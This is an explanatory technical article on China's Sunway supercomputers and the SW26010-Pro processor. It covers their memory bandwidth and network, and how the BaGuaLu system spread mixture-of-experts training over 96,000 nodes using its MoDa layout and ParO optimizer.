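# Sunway supercomputers and the training of very large AI models on Chinese-made processors

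## What are the Sunway supercomputers, and what does training a large model require?

Sunway is a family of Chinese supercomputers that run on Chinese-designed processors. A supercomputer consists of many thousands of computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network so they can work on one problem together. The two most important Sunway machines are Sunway TaihuLight, which opened in 2016, and a successor more than ten times as fast, which came into use around 2021. Both are used mainly for science and engineering, but in 2021 a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing used the successor to run BaGuaLu, a software system for training AI models with trillions of parameters. Most large-scale AI training depends on American-designed chips, so the run is relevant to the policy questions of whether export controls can limit a state's training capacity and whether an international agreement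 on AI could keep track of it.

The usual measure of a computer's speed in this field is FLOPS, the number of floating-point operations it performs per second. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. One PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOPS, and one EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOPS. An "exascale" machine reaches at least 1 EFLOPS.

### From TaihuLight to the new Sunway machine

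The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC) built TaihuLight, which is hosted at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, near Shanghai, according to *MD Simulation of Hundred-Billion-Metal-Atom Cascade Collision on Sunway Taihulight* (2021). The machine has 40,960 nodes, each with one 260-core SW26010 processor. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), the computer scientist Jack Dongarra gives its theoretical peak as 125.4 PFLOPS and its measured speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL) as 93 PFLOPS. HPL measures how fast a machine solves one very large system of linear equations, and the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranks machines by the result.

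TaihuLight topped four TOP500 lists in 2016 and 2017, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026), so it held first place until the next list came out in June 2018. The Next Platform, a trade publication on large computers, wrote in February 2021 that TaihuLight led until November 2018. That appears to be a mistake, since TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) dates the last Chinese lead before this year to 2017.

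According to the same 2021 article from The Next Platform, the Chinese government set three teams to design exascale machines from entirely separate components: NRCPC, the National University of Defense Technology and the server maker Sugon. NRCPC's published plan was for more than 80,000 nodes and a peak of about 1 EFLOPS. The machine it eventually built, here called the new Sunway machine, is larger than planned.

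The operators never submitted the machine to the TOP500. Outsiders learned of it in pieces during 2021, first from press reports and then from a talk by David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, at that year's main supercomputing conference. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* noted that some of what Kahaner presented matched peer-reviewed papers by people who had used the machine. FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500* reported the speed from the talk as a "purported" 1.05 EFLOPS on HPL, out of a 1.3 EFLOPS peak. The Next Platform's co-editor, Timothy Prickett Morgan, gives 1.22 EFLOPS (printed as "petaflops", plainly a slip) in *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (2026), and mentions a rumour that the full machine was running by March 2021.

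These two scores may not be independent. Each is about 81 percent of the peak for the machine size behind it, so the later score could be the earlier one scaled up to more nodes. Either score would put the machine fourth on the June 2026 list, just above Aurora in the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) still lists no Sunway system in the top five for November 2026. LineShine, an unrelated Chinese machine in Shenzhen, is first.

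The new Sunway machine has no official entry, and its name varies. Journalists write OceanLight or OceanLite, and researchers mostly write "new Sunway" or "new-generation Sunway". The processor is usually called the SW26010-Pro, but *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) calls it the SW26010P and *TensorMD* (2023) calls it the SW39000. The descriptions agree closely enough to show that these are the same chip, with 390 cores in six identical blocks and 96 GB of memory. *TensorMD* also describes both the processors and the network chips as Chinese-developed.

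Five years after the machine started up, public sources still disagree about where it is. An early article on the prototype, TOP500's *Prototypes of China's Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities*, said the full machine would go to the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan. In March 2022 The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* placed it in Wuxi, beside TaihuLight. By 2026 Morgan was writing in the same publication that it was in Qingdao. That is plausible, because a marine science laboratory there helped NRCPC develop the prototype, but it remains unconfirmed. Every account names NRCPC as the builder, but the operator depends on which city is right.

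They disagree less about its size. BaGuaLu ran on 96,000 nodes, so the machine has at least that many. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a run on 98,304 of the machine's 102,400 nodes. The 2022 programme of PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming, includes a graph-search run on 103,912 processors with over 40 million cores in total. That total fits 390 cores per processor, so this was presumably the same machine. The quantum-circuit simulation in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* used 107,520 processors, and *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) gives that number as the size of the whole machine, with a peak of 1.5 EFLOPS.

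Each supernode contains 256 neighbouring nodes. The counts of 102,400 and 107,520 nodes equal exactly 400 and 420 supernodes, which suggests that different teams had access to different numbers of supernodes or counted spares differently. The 5 percent difference does not change any conclusion about AI training. The Next Platform had a hunch that the design might extend to 163,840 nodes, but none of the runs above used close to that many.

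### What happens when a model trains

A large AI model performs a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and some models also turn patches of an image into tokens. Pretraining is the first phase of training and, for most models, requires by far the most computation. During this phase, the model processes a vast number of tokens and learns to predict missing or upcoming ones.

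Training proceeds in steps, each on a batch of examples. In the forward pass, the computer runs the batch through the model and measures how wrong the predictions are. In the backward pass, it works back through the model from the error to calculate how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The full list of these sensitivities is the gradient. A procedure called the optimizer then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Common optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, which takes extra memory for each parameter.

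A simple rule gives the total arithmetic, or training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one number and the result is added to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes 4 more because it does two calculations of the same size, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to compute the parameter's gradient. The optimizer's own arithmetic happens once per batch, so it adds little per token when the batch contains many tokens.

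For a model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A machine that sustained 1 PFLOPS would need about 33 hours for this, and one that sustained 1 EFLOPS would need two minutes.

The rule leaves out some work, such as the comparisons between tokens, which require much more computation in long texts. It also counts only the arithmetic that the training method requires. Programmers short of memory often discard intermediate results and compute them again, which keeps the hardware busier without training the model any further. The rule is still accurate enough for nearly everything that follows. It also shows that a parameter count alone is not a measure of how much training took place, since even a huge model uses very little compute if it trains for only ten steps.

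The word "active" matters because some models use only part of their parameters for each token. An ordinary model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing network picks one or a few of them for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters might use only 1 billion for any one token, so its arithmetic per token would match that of the small model in the example, but it would still need enough memory to store all 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models can therefore have trillions of parameters while requiring only modest computation, so their parameter counts are not directly comparable with those of ordinary models.

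### Why a TOP500 score says little about training speed

A computer stores a fractional number in a fixed number of bits. With 64 bits it keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, with 32 bits about seven, and with the common 16-bit format, FP16, about three. Another 16-bit format, BF16, is less precise than FP16 but covers a much wider range of magnitudes. Numbers stored in fewer bits take less memory and less time to move. The circuits that multiply them are also smaller, so a chip can fit more of these circuits.

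Scientific simulation generally needs the long format. Guo and colleagues, who simulate burning fuel in rocket engines, describe a typical problem as having a trillion grid cells and running for millions of time steps. Each step starts from the results of the last, so small rounding errors can build up until they overwhelm the physical effects being simulated. Neural networks can tolerate much more rounding error. The gradient is already a rough estimate, because it is computed from one batch of an enormous body of data, so a little rounding rarely matters.

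Rounding does matter in some parts of training. Near the value 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers lie about 0.001 apart, so a parameter of 1.0 that should grow by 0.0001 rounds back to 1.0. The standard remedy is mixed precision, which uses 16-bit numbers for most of the multiplication and 32- or 64-bit numbers for sensitive parts such as the stored parameters that the optimizer updates.

The rocket simulation combines low- and high-precision arithmetic in one program. Guo and colleagues replaced the chemistry calculations with neural networks and ran those in 16 bits, while keeping the equation solvers at 64. With 16-bit rather than 32-bit networks, the program's speed on the new Sunway machine rose from 439 to 1,186 PFLOPS, and its largest relative error in temperature rose from 1.49 to 1.51 percent. The networks had already been trained, and low precision is easier to use when running a network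 than when training one.

Their first attempt also shows that peak speed can be a poor guide to actual speed. Switching to 16 bits made the matrix multiplications 4.24 times as fast but cut total time in the networks by only 29 percent, because a simple function applied between the layers was taking up most of the time. The team had to replace that function with a lookup table, and even then the program reached only 21.8 percent of the machine's 16-bit peak. Estimates of training time depend on this share, called the utilisation, as much as on the peak.

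HPL requires 64-bit accuracy, so TOP500 ranks are based on arithmetic that AI training mostly avoids. A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets machines do most of the work in lower precision, and its rankings differ a good deal. In the June 2026 TOP500 results, LineShine led HPL with 2.198 EFLOPS but came fourth on HPL-MxP with 7.92 EFLOPS. Aurora scored 1.012 EFLOPS on HPL and 11.6 EFLOPS on HPL-MxP. HPL-MxP still only tests how fast a machine solves equations, with none of the token traffic of a mixture-of-experts model. The new Sunway machine's missing TOP500 entry therefore matters less than it seems to, because the useful evidence is its 16-bit speed in actual training runs.

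### Spreading one model over many nodes

A single node does not have enough memory to train a very large model. One common mixed-precision recipe needs 16 bytes per parameter, including the gradient and the optimizer's running averages. At that rate, 6 billion parameters would fill the 96 GB of memory on a new Sunway node, leaving no room for the data passing through the model. A single node would also take too long to do the arithmetic. Programmers therefore divide the work among many nodes, and two methods of doing this matter most for BaGuaLu.

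Data parallelism gives every node, or every small group of nodes, a copy of the same parameters and a different share of the batch. Each copy computes a gradient from its share, and the nodes must average these gradients before the optimizer acts so that the copies stay identical. They do this with an operation called All-Reduce, in which every node contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum of all the lists. The amount of data exchanged grows with the number of parameters in each copy, so putting a full copy of a model with trillions of parameters on every node would require too much communication even if the nodes had enough memory.

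Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models. It places different experts on different nodes, so adding nodes adds parameters. A token and the expert that the router chose for it may be on different nodes, so the nodes perform an All-to-All, in which each node sends different data to each of the others. After the experts process the tokens, a second All-to-All returns the results. The backward pass repeats both exchanges. This happens at every layer that has experts.

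All-to-All puts a heavy load on a network because the messages are all different and nodes can't combine them. In an All-Reduce, nodes can add up partial sums along the way, so the traffic stays manageable as the machine grows. A machine with 96,000 nodes has about 9.2 billion sender-receiver pairs, and if each pair exchanged its own small message at every layer that uses All-to-All, the processors would spend most of their time waiting.

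## How do the SW26010-Pro chip and its network handle AI arithmetic?

A processor can reach its peak speed only if its cores never have to wait for data. On the new Sunway machine, keeping the cores supplied takes a lot of programming, because software must manage much of the data movement that most processors handle automatically.

### Inside one node

Each node has one SW26010-Pro processor, which contains six core groups connected by a ring-shaped network. In each group, one managing core runs the operating system's threads and assigns work to 64 computing cores, which are arranged in an 8×8 grid and do nearly all the arithmetic. Each group also has its own 16 GB of DDR4, the standard memory of ordinary servers. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* gives each group's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between its memory and its cores, as 51.2 gigabytes per second (GB/s).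 The whole node therefore has 96 GB of main memory and a bandwidth of 307.2 GB/s.

Every computing core has a vector unit, a circuit that applies one instruction to a row of numbers at once. The row is 512 bits wide, enough for eight 64-bit numbers or thirty-two 16-bit ones. Each core also has 256 KB of fast local memory. The programmer normally decides what this memory holds, whereas most processors have caches, which automatically keep copies of recently used data. A program can turn up to 128 KB of the local memory into a cache, according to Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2021) in *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer*.

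The paper on BaGuaLu gives the processor's peak as 14.03 TFLOPS (1 TFLOPS is 10^12 FLOPS) in the 64-bit and 32-bit formats, FP64 and FP32, and 55.30 TFLOPS in the 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. Other sources put the FP64 peak at about 13.8 TFLOPS, almost certainly because they leave out the six managing cores. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's secretive Sunway Pro CPU quadruples performance over its predecessor*, the computing cores run at 2.25 GHz and the managing cores at 2.10 GHz. In each clock cycle, a computing core can do one multiplication and one addition on each of eight 64-bit numbers, or 16 FLOP, so 384 of them reach 384 × 16 × 2.25 × 10^9 = 13.82 TFLOPS. jia.je's Chinese-language *Sunway 处理器架构分析* lists the managing core of the older SW26010 at 16 FLOP per cycle as well. If the new one matches it, six of them add 0.20 TFLOPS, for a total of 14.03. The computing cores alone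 account for the 16-bit peak, since 384 of them doing 64 FLOP per cycle reach 55.30 TFLOPS.

Published figures differ more seriously for FP32. Tom's Hardware lists 27.6 TFLOPS, twice the BaGuaLu figure, and the reference page *New Sunway* gives both. The vector unit is 512 bits wide, enough for sixteen 32-bit numbers, which would suggest the higher figure. But according to jia.je, the old chip used only half its vector width for 32-bit numbers, so it was no faster at FP32 than at FP64. The new chip seems to have the same limit. *Validating quantum-supremacy experiments with exact and fast tensor network contraction* (2022) gives 14 TFLOPS, and the percentages of peak that Guo and colleagues report for their rocket simulation imply a peak of 13.8 TFLOPS per node. If the lower figure is right, any part of training that needs 32 bits runs at a quarter of the 16-bit speed.

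### How data reaches the cores

A core's 256 KB of local memory can hold only a tiny piece of a model, so a program must keep loading data from main memory. The BaGuaLu team measured how much data a node could move per second in each of four ways.

The simplest way for a core to read main memory is an ordinary load instruction, which fetches one small item while the core waits. Loads delivered 0.24 GB/s, less than a thousandth of the theoretical 307 GB/s. On the older chip, the wait is more than 120 clock cycles, according to jia.je. A core running at its peak rate could do nearly a thousand FLOP in that time.

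Direct memory access, or DMA, delivered 45.3 GB/s. A core issues one request for a whole block of data, and separate circuitry copies it into local memory while the core can do other work.

The team then let only the cores on the diagonal of each 8×8 grid fetch data by DMA and had them pass it directly to the other cores. This raised the rate to 169.1 GB/s. The diagonal has one core in every row and every column, so these eight cores can supply the whole grid. Main memory presumably then receives fewer, larger requests and does not have to send the same data separately to several cores. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) also report in *SW-TNC* that transfers between cores in one core group peak at more than 800 GB/s, about 16 times the group's bandwidth to main memory, but warn that small transfers lose this advantage.

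Finally, rearranging the transfer calls brought the rate to 240.2 GB/s, 78 percent of the theoretical maximum and a thousand times the rate of plain loads.

DMA can run much faster than 45.3 GB/s. Zhu and colleagues sustained about 224 GB/s, or 73 percent of the theoretical bandwidth, in an unrelated program. The lower figure probably comes from the pattern of requests. Two programs that both use DMA can differ fivefold in bandwidth, and AI software written for other processors will not reach the higher figure until someone rewrites its innermost routines for this chip.

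### Does the chip have too little memory bandwidth?

Tom's Hardware names weak caches and insufficient memory bandwidth as the SW26010-Pro's two main drawbacks, and doubts that machines built from it could deliver exascale speeds on real problems. One way to test the bandwidth complaint is to divide the chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth, which gives the number of FLOP it must do for each byte it fetches to keep its cores busy. The higher this number is, the harder it is for a program to keep them busy. The table compares the chip with Nvidia's H100, an American AI processor introduced in 2022, using Nvidia's specifications for the fastest version.

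| | SW26010-Pro | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 peak | 14.03 TFLOPS | 67 TFLOPS |
| 16-bit peak | 55.30 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 307.2 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| FLOP per byte at FP64 | 46 | 20 |
| FLOP per byte at 16 bits | 180 | 295 |
| On-chip memory, without registers | 96 MB | 83 MB |

The criticism holds at FP64. The Sunway chip must do more than twice as much arithmetic per byte as the H100, and 4.5 times as much if the comparison excludes the H100's matrix-multiplication circuits, which many scientific programs cannot use. The problem has grown since TaihuLight, because the new processor has 4.5 times the peak speed of the old one but only 2.25 times the bandwidth, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

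Their own results on the HPCG benchmark show how much this can slow a program. The benchmark solves systems of equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero, as in many physical simulations. Its main operations do only about 0.15 to 0.23 FLOP per byte, hundreds of times too few to keep the cores busy. After heavy optimization, it reached 5.91 PFLOPS on 108,960 nodes, or 0.4 percent of peak. When the team broke the benchmark's rules and recomputed the coefficients as needed instead of fetching them from memory, the speed rose to 27.6 PFLOPS. That is still under 2 percent of peak, but the almost fivefold gain leaves little doubt that memory traffic was the bottleneck. Other scientific codes do somewhat better. *PWDFT-SW* (2024) mentions a quantum-chemistry program that reached 5 percent of peak on 35.9 million cores.

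At 16 bits the comparison reverses, and the Sunway chip needs 180 FLOP per byte to keep its cores busy, against the H100's 295. Even at the 240.2 GB/s that BaGuaLu achieved, it needs 230, still fewer than the H100 would need at its full theoretical bandwidth. The H100 needs more because it has about 11 times the Sunway chip's memory bandwidth but 18 times its 16-bit speed. The Sunway chip is slow at AI work mainly because it does less arithmetic per second.

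The kind of work matters at least as much as precision. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP, while reading both and writing the result moves only 3n² numbers. At 16 bits, each number takes 2 bytes, so the multiplication performs n/3 FLOP per byte, and matrices of about 540×540 are enough to reach 180 FLOP per byte. At FP64, each number takes four times as many bytes and the chip runs at about a quarter of the speed, so the required size is almost the same. Large matrix multiplications can therefore keep the chip busy in either format. Neural networks consist mostly of such multiplications, whereas much FP64 simulation resembles HPCG.

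For a mixture-of-experts model, the same calculation gives a minimum number of tokens per expert. If an expert receives m tokens at once, each of its parameters takes part in m multiplications and m additions, which is 2m FLOP for 2 bytes fetched, or m FLOP per byte. The expert needs at least 180 tokens to keep the cores busy at the theoretical bandwidth, and about 230 at the measured 240.2 GB/s. With the simple DMA method, at 45.3 GB/s, it would need more than 1,200. These are minimum figures because they ignore the traffic for the tokens themselves, but a large batch can meet them if the router spreads tokens fairly evenly. An expert that receives only 20 tokens would leave the cores idle most of the time.

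The complaint about caches is partly right. The local memories add up to 384 × 256 KB = 96 MB, six times the total on the old chip. The H100 has 50 MB of shared cache and 33 MB spread over its 132 processing blocks. The totals are similar, but the Sunway chip has about 20 times as much on-chip memory relative to its 16-bit speed. However, its 96 MB is split into 384 separate pieces. A core's 256 KB can hold three equal square blocks of 16-bit numbers, two for the inputs and one for the result, only up to about 209 numbers on a side. That gives 70 FLOP per byte and limits the processor to less than 40 percent of its 16-bit peak. The 64 cores of a group have 16 MB between them, enough for blocks of about 1,670 on a side and more than 550 FLOP per byte. The cores must therefore share data through the direct path between them to get near peak speed, and the program has to organize the sharing.

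### The network between nodes

The network has two levels. Within a supernode, all 256 nodes can exchange data at full speed at the same time. The links between supernodes are oversubscribed, meaning that the nodes can together produce more traffic than those links can carry. *New Sunway* gives the ratio as 16:3, so if all the nodes in a supernode send data to other supernodes at once, each gets about 19 percent of its full speed. The Next Platform wrongly placed the oversubscription inside the supernode, though it also called that network "non-blocking", which means that it has no such limit. A separate network carries files to and from storage, so reading training data and saving copies of the model do not have to compete with this traffic.

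The limit barely affects programs that communicate mostly with nearby nodes, and All-Reduce can largely avoid it too. The nodes in a supernode first add up their gradients, with each node keeping 1/256 of the sum. They then exchange only these portions with other supernodes and share the finished result within their own supernode at full speed.

All-to-All has no such shortcut, because every message is different. BaGuaLu ran on 96,000 nodes, or 375 supernodes. For any one node, only 255 of the 95,999 possible recipients are in the same supernode, so if tokens go to experts at random, 99.7 percent of the data has to leave the supernode. The exchange then takes at least 16/3, or about 5.3, times as long as it would on a network with full speed everywhere. Small messages can slow it further. A node with 96 MB to distribute evenly would send only about 1 KB to each recipient, and the fixed time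 needed to start each message could easily exceed the time needed to transmit it. BaGuaLu reduced the number of long-distance messages by organizing the exchange around the supernodes.

### The 5-EFLOPS benchmark

The highest published 16-bit speed for the whole machine is 5 EFLOPS on about 40 million cores, reported in a 2023 paper, *5 ExaFlop/s HPL-MxP Benchmark with Linear Scalability*. HPL-MxP is the low-precision companion to the TOP500 benchmark. The machine's theoretical 16-bit peak is 5.66 EFLOPS with 102,400 nodes and 5.95 EFLOPS with 107,520, so the result is between 84 and 88 percent of peak.

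*HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) describes how a program can solve linear equations mostly in low precision and still reach 64-bit accuracy. The program splits the matrix of coefficients into two triangular matrices in low precision, which makes it easy to calculate a rough solution. It then measures the remaining error in 64-bit precision and improves the solution repeatedly until it passes ordinary HPL's accuracy test. The score is a fixed number of operations, about (2/3)n³ for n equations, divided by the total time. Since that number doesn't depend on the operations the machine actually performed, Dongarra and Luszczek do not regard the result as traditional FLOPS.

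For large n, the low-precision stage takes nearly all the time, and the reference page *HPL MxP* concludes that the benchmark in effect measures how fast a machine multiplies low-precision matrices. Some machines gain far more from low precision than others. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* puts LineShine's HPL-MxP score at 3.6 times its HPL score and the ratio for American machines with accelerator chips at more than nine. For the new Sunway machine the ratio is between 4 and 5, depending on which unofficial HPL score one uses. That is about what one would expect from a chip whose 16-bit peak is four times its 64-bit peak.

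In practice, a score on this benchmark is an upper bound for training speed, partly because of the size of the matrices. Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026) explain in *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* that the arithmetic in each step grows with the square of the remaining matrix size, while the communication grows only in proportion to the size. People running the benchmark therefore choose the largest matrix that fits in memory. On the American machine Aurora, this was a system of 57.7 million equations. The scoring formula gives 1.28 × 10^23 operations for it, or about 38 million for every number in the matrix, so the time spent moving each number hardly matters. A team training a model can't freely enlarge its matrices, because their dimensions depend on the model's design and on how many tokens reach each expert.

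The benchmark also needs much less communication than a mixture-of-experts model. It has no All-to-All between all the nodes. It also omits some of the communication in ordinary HPL, because its matrices are easy enough to solve without pivoting, the reordering of rows that protects against large rounding errors. "Linear scalability" in the Sunway paper's title means that speed grew in proportion to the number of nodes, which is much harder to achieve when most of the data must pass through links with 3/16 of the full capacity.

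Training also includes slower work. Guo and colleagues note that the chip has no special circuits for exponentials, which the functions between a neural network's layers often use. If a tenth of the arithmetic has to run in 32 bits at a quarter of the speed, that alone limits the program to 77 percent of the 16-bit peak. The optimizer does very little arithmetic per byte, but it must go through all the parameters and their running averages at every step. If these filled a node's 96 GB, reading them once at 240 GB/s would take 0.4 seconds, and writing them back would take about as long.

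In other programs on the same machine, speed falls quickly as the work becomes less uniform. The quantum-circuit simulation in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* reached 4.4 EFLOPS in a mixture of 16- and 32-bit arithmetic, about 74 percent of the 16-bit peak. It consists largely of matrix multiplications and splits into independent tasks, so the nodes rarely communicate. The rocket simulation, which also has to solve gas-flow equations and exchange data between neighbouring regions, reached only about a fifth of that peak, even though it did not have to train its neural networks.

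## How did BaGuaLu spread training over 96,000 nodes?

BaGuaLu, named after an alchemist's furnace in Chinese legend, trains mixture-of-experts models on the new Sunway machine. Its developers presented it at PPoPP in 2022. *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2022), a companion article in Chinese, lists the main problems they faced: how to divide the work, how to store the data, which precision to use and how to keep the experts equally busy. Most of their solutions depend on particular features of the chip and the network.

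### One process per node

A process is a running program with its own region of memory. Programmers on Sunway machines often start one process for each core group, because each group has its own managing core and 16 GB of memory. BaGuaLu starts only one process per node and lets it use all six groups. It can do this because the chip has an "all-chip shared mode" that unites the main memory of the six groups, as Chen and colleagues explain in *SW-TNC*.

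In the BaGuaLu team's tests, using one process instead of six made training 1.28 times as fast at FP32 and 1.47 times as fast in mixed precision, and cut memory use by 53 percent and 68 percent respectively. Memory use probably fell because six processes each store their own copy of any parameters that data parallelism replicates, while a single process stores only one. Removing five of the six copies frees 83 percent of the space all six took up. If the whole saving came from this, the six copies must have filled about 64 percent of the memory at FP32 and 82 percent in mixed precision.

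Running one process per node instead of six is faster, probably for several reasons. Six processes on each of 96,000 nodes would make 576,000 processes and about 332 billion sender-receiver pairs, 36 times as many pairs as with one process per node. A single process can also split an expert's parameters among the node's core groups, which each multiply their part with the same tokens. The node then fetches each parameter from main memory once instead of six times.

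The drawback is that a core now often needs data from another group's memory, which has to travel over the ring connecting the groups. If all six groups read from the same memory at once, they also have to queue. Zheng Weimin, one of BaGuaLu's developers, described the team's remedies in a talk reported by a Chinese newspaper (谢 and 张, 2023, *软硬件协同优化助力大模型应用*). Letting only the diagonal cores fetch data reduces the number of requests on the ring, and ordering the groups' reads spreads the load over their memories. Zheng put the combined gain at 5.3 times, which matches the team's bandwidth measurements.

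### MoDa and the slow links between supernodes

BaGuaLu combines expert parallelism with data parallelism in a scheme called MoDa. Different nodes hold different experts, but each expert has several copies, which process different tokens. The nodes use All-to-All to send tokens to their experts and All-Reduce to average gradients across the copies of each expert. Only one of these exchanges can stay entirely inside the supernodes, where the network runs at full speed.

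The intuitive choice is to keep each All-to-All within a supernode by giving every supernode a full set of experts. All-to-All is harder on a network than All-Reduce, and it happens more often. *Piper* (2026), a paper on training such models on supercomputers, counts four All-to-Alls per training step for every layer with experts, while an All-Reduce can wait until the gradients are ready.

MoDa puts the copies of one expert in the same supernode and different experts in different supernodes, so the All-Reduce for the experts stays inside each supernode and the All-to-All goes over the slower links between supernodes.

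The reason is the amount of data. Suppose each node has to send 16 units of data for All-Reduce and 1 unit for All-to-All. If sending one unit takes one unit of time inside a supernode, it takes 16/3 units of time between supernodes because of the 16:3 oversubscription.

| | MoDa | Full set of experts in each supernode |
|---|---|---|
| All-Reduce time | 16 | 16 × 16/3 = 85.3 |
| All-to-All time | 1 × 16/3 = 5.3 | 1 |
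| Total | 21.3 | 86.3 |

MoDa would therefore cut communication time by a factor of four. More generally, if a node sends R units of data for All-Reduce and A for All-to-All, MoDa takes R + 16A/3 units of time and the intuitive layout takes A + 16R/3. The intuitive layout takes 13/3 × (R − A) longer, so MoDa is faster whenever All-Reduce moves more data than All-to-All.

For a large expert, a ratio of 16 is realistic. A typical expert consists of two matrices, one that expands each token's list of d numbers to 4d and one that shrinks it back to d. Together they have 8d² parameters, and their gradient takes 16d² bytes at 16 bits. In an efficient All-Reduce, each node sends about twice the size of the gradient, or 32d² bytes. If each node holds one expert, and that expert receives m tokens per step, each node sends about 4 × 2md = 8md bytes in the four All-to-All operations. The ratio is then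 4d/m, which is 16 if d is 4,096 and m is 1,024. With the same d, MoDa would lose its advantage only if each copy of the expert received more than 16,384 tokens per step.

The two-stage All-Reduce described earlier, in which nodes first add up gradients within their supernode, works only if neighbouring nodes hold copies of the same parameters. In the intuitive layout, each node in a supernode holds a different expert, so the method would not help with the experts' gradients. It still works for the layers that every node shares, such as attention, which relates the tokens of a text to one another.

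MoDa also makes the All-to-All messages larger. If all 256 nodes in a supernode hold the same expert, each node needs to exchange tokens with only one node in each of the other 374 supernodes. A node with 96 MB to distribute would then send about 256 KB to each partner, compared with 1 KB if it had to send data to all 96,000 nodes.

In the team's comparison, training ran at 386 PFLOPS with MoDa and 235 PFLOPS with the other layout. The gain was 64 percent rather than fourfold because the nodes also have to do the arithmetic, which takes equally long in both layouts. If the ratio of 16 held in this test and the nodes never computed and communicated at the same time, communication would have taken about 21 percent of each step with MoDa and 52 percent without it.

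Designers of later systems have mostly tried to reduce the All-to-All traffic on the slow links. *X-MoE* (2025) addresses the problem on Frontier, an American supercomputer whose links run at up to 200 GB/s within a node and 25 GB/s between nodes. Current models often send each token to several experts, and ordinary software sends a separate copy to each expert, even when some of them share a node and one copy would be enough. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a related method in which nodes first gather all the tokens, then discard those their experts don't need, and then distribute the rest among their processors. With experts spread over 16 devices, this method raised training throughput by about 15 percent.

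Another option is to add a penalty during training that encourages the router to choose experts on nearby devices, as *TA-MoE* does (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023). In a small test with four processors in two nodes, sending a larger share of the data within each node cut the time of an exchange from 14.0 to 10.8 milliseconds. The penalty would be of little use with MoDa, because a node's closest neighbours hold the same expert as the node itself.

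### ParO and the memory cost of copies

Copies of experts use up memory that could hold other parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, 96,000 nodes with 96 GB each could hold 576 trillion parameters if each expert were stored only once. With 256 copies of each expert, the limit would be 2.25 trillion. Both figures leave no room for the tokens passing through the model, so the real limits are lower.

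BaGuaLu's optimizer, ParO, reduces the memory and computation needed when several nodes hold copies of the same expert. In the common mixed-precision recipe, the 16-bit parameter and its gradient take 4 of the 16 bytes stored per parameter, and the optimizer uses the other 12 for a 32-bit version of the parameter and two running averages. ParO divides this optimizer data among the nodes with the same expert, so each node updates only its share of the expert and then sends the new values to the others. Without ParO, all these nodes would store the same optimizer data and calculate the same updates.

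This adds little communication. Partway through an All-Reduce, each node holds the finished sum for one portion of the gradient. The optimizer can update the matching parameters at that point, and the nodes then share the updated parameters instead of the gradient sums. Each node also reads and writes less optimizer data. If there are 256 copies of an expert, each node handles only 1/256 of that expert's optimizer data.

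With r copies, the memory needed on each node falls from 16 to 4 + 12/r bytes per parameter. With 256 copies, the limit on model size rises from 2.25 to about 8.9 trillion parameters. If each expert exists only once, ParO saves no memory on the experts, but it can still divide the optimizer data for the layers that all nodes share.

MoDa is also preferable for very large models because the intuitive layout has to fit all the experts into one supernode. A supernode's 256 nodes can hold about 1.5 trillion parameters without ParO and 6.1 trillion with it. In a larger model, tokens have to leave the supernode in any layout, so only the All-Reduce can stay inside it.

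The largest model that the team reports has 174 trillion parameters. It would leave room for at most three copies of each expert without ParO, or ten with it. Even with ten copies, each full set of experts would be spread over 9,600 nodes. A node with 96 MB to distribute would send only 10 KB to each of them, losing most of the benefit of large messages. The measured gain of 64 percent therefore may not apply to a model of this size.

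### SWIPE and the busiest expert

Routers tend to send far more tokens to some experts than others. The busiest node then delays all the rest, because no node can start the next layer until the All-to-All has returned every result. A machine with 96,000 nodes is especially vulnerable to this delay. *Fine-grained MoE Load Balancing with Linear Programming* (2025) tracks the imbalance during a training run and finds it strongest in the early steps, with large changes from one small batch to the next.

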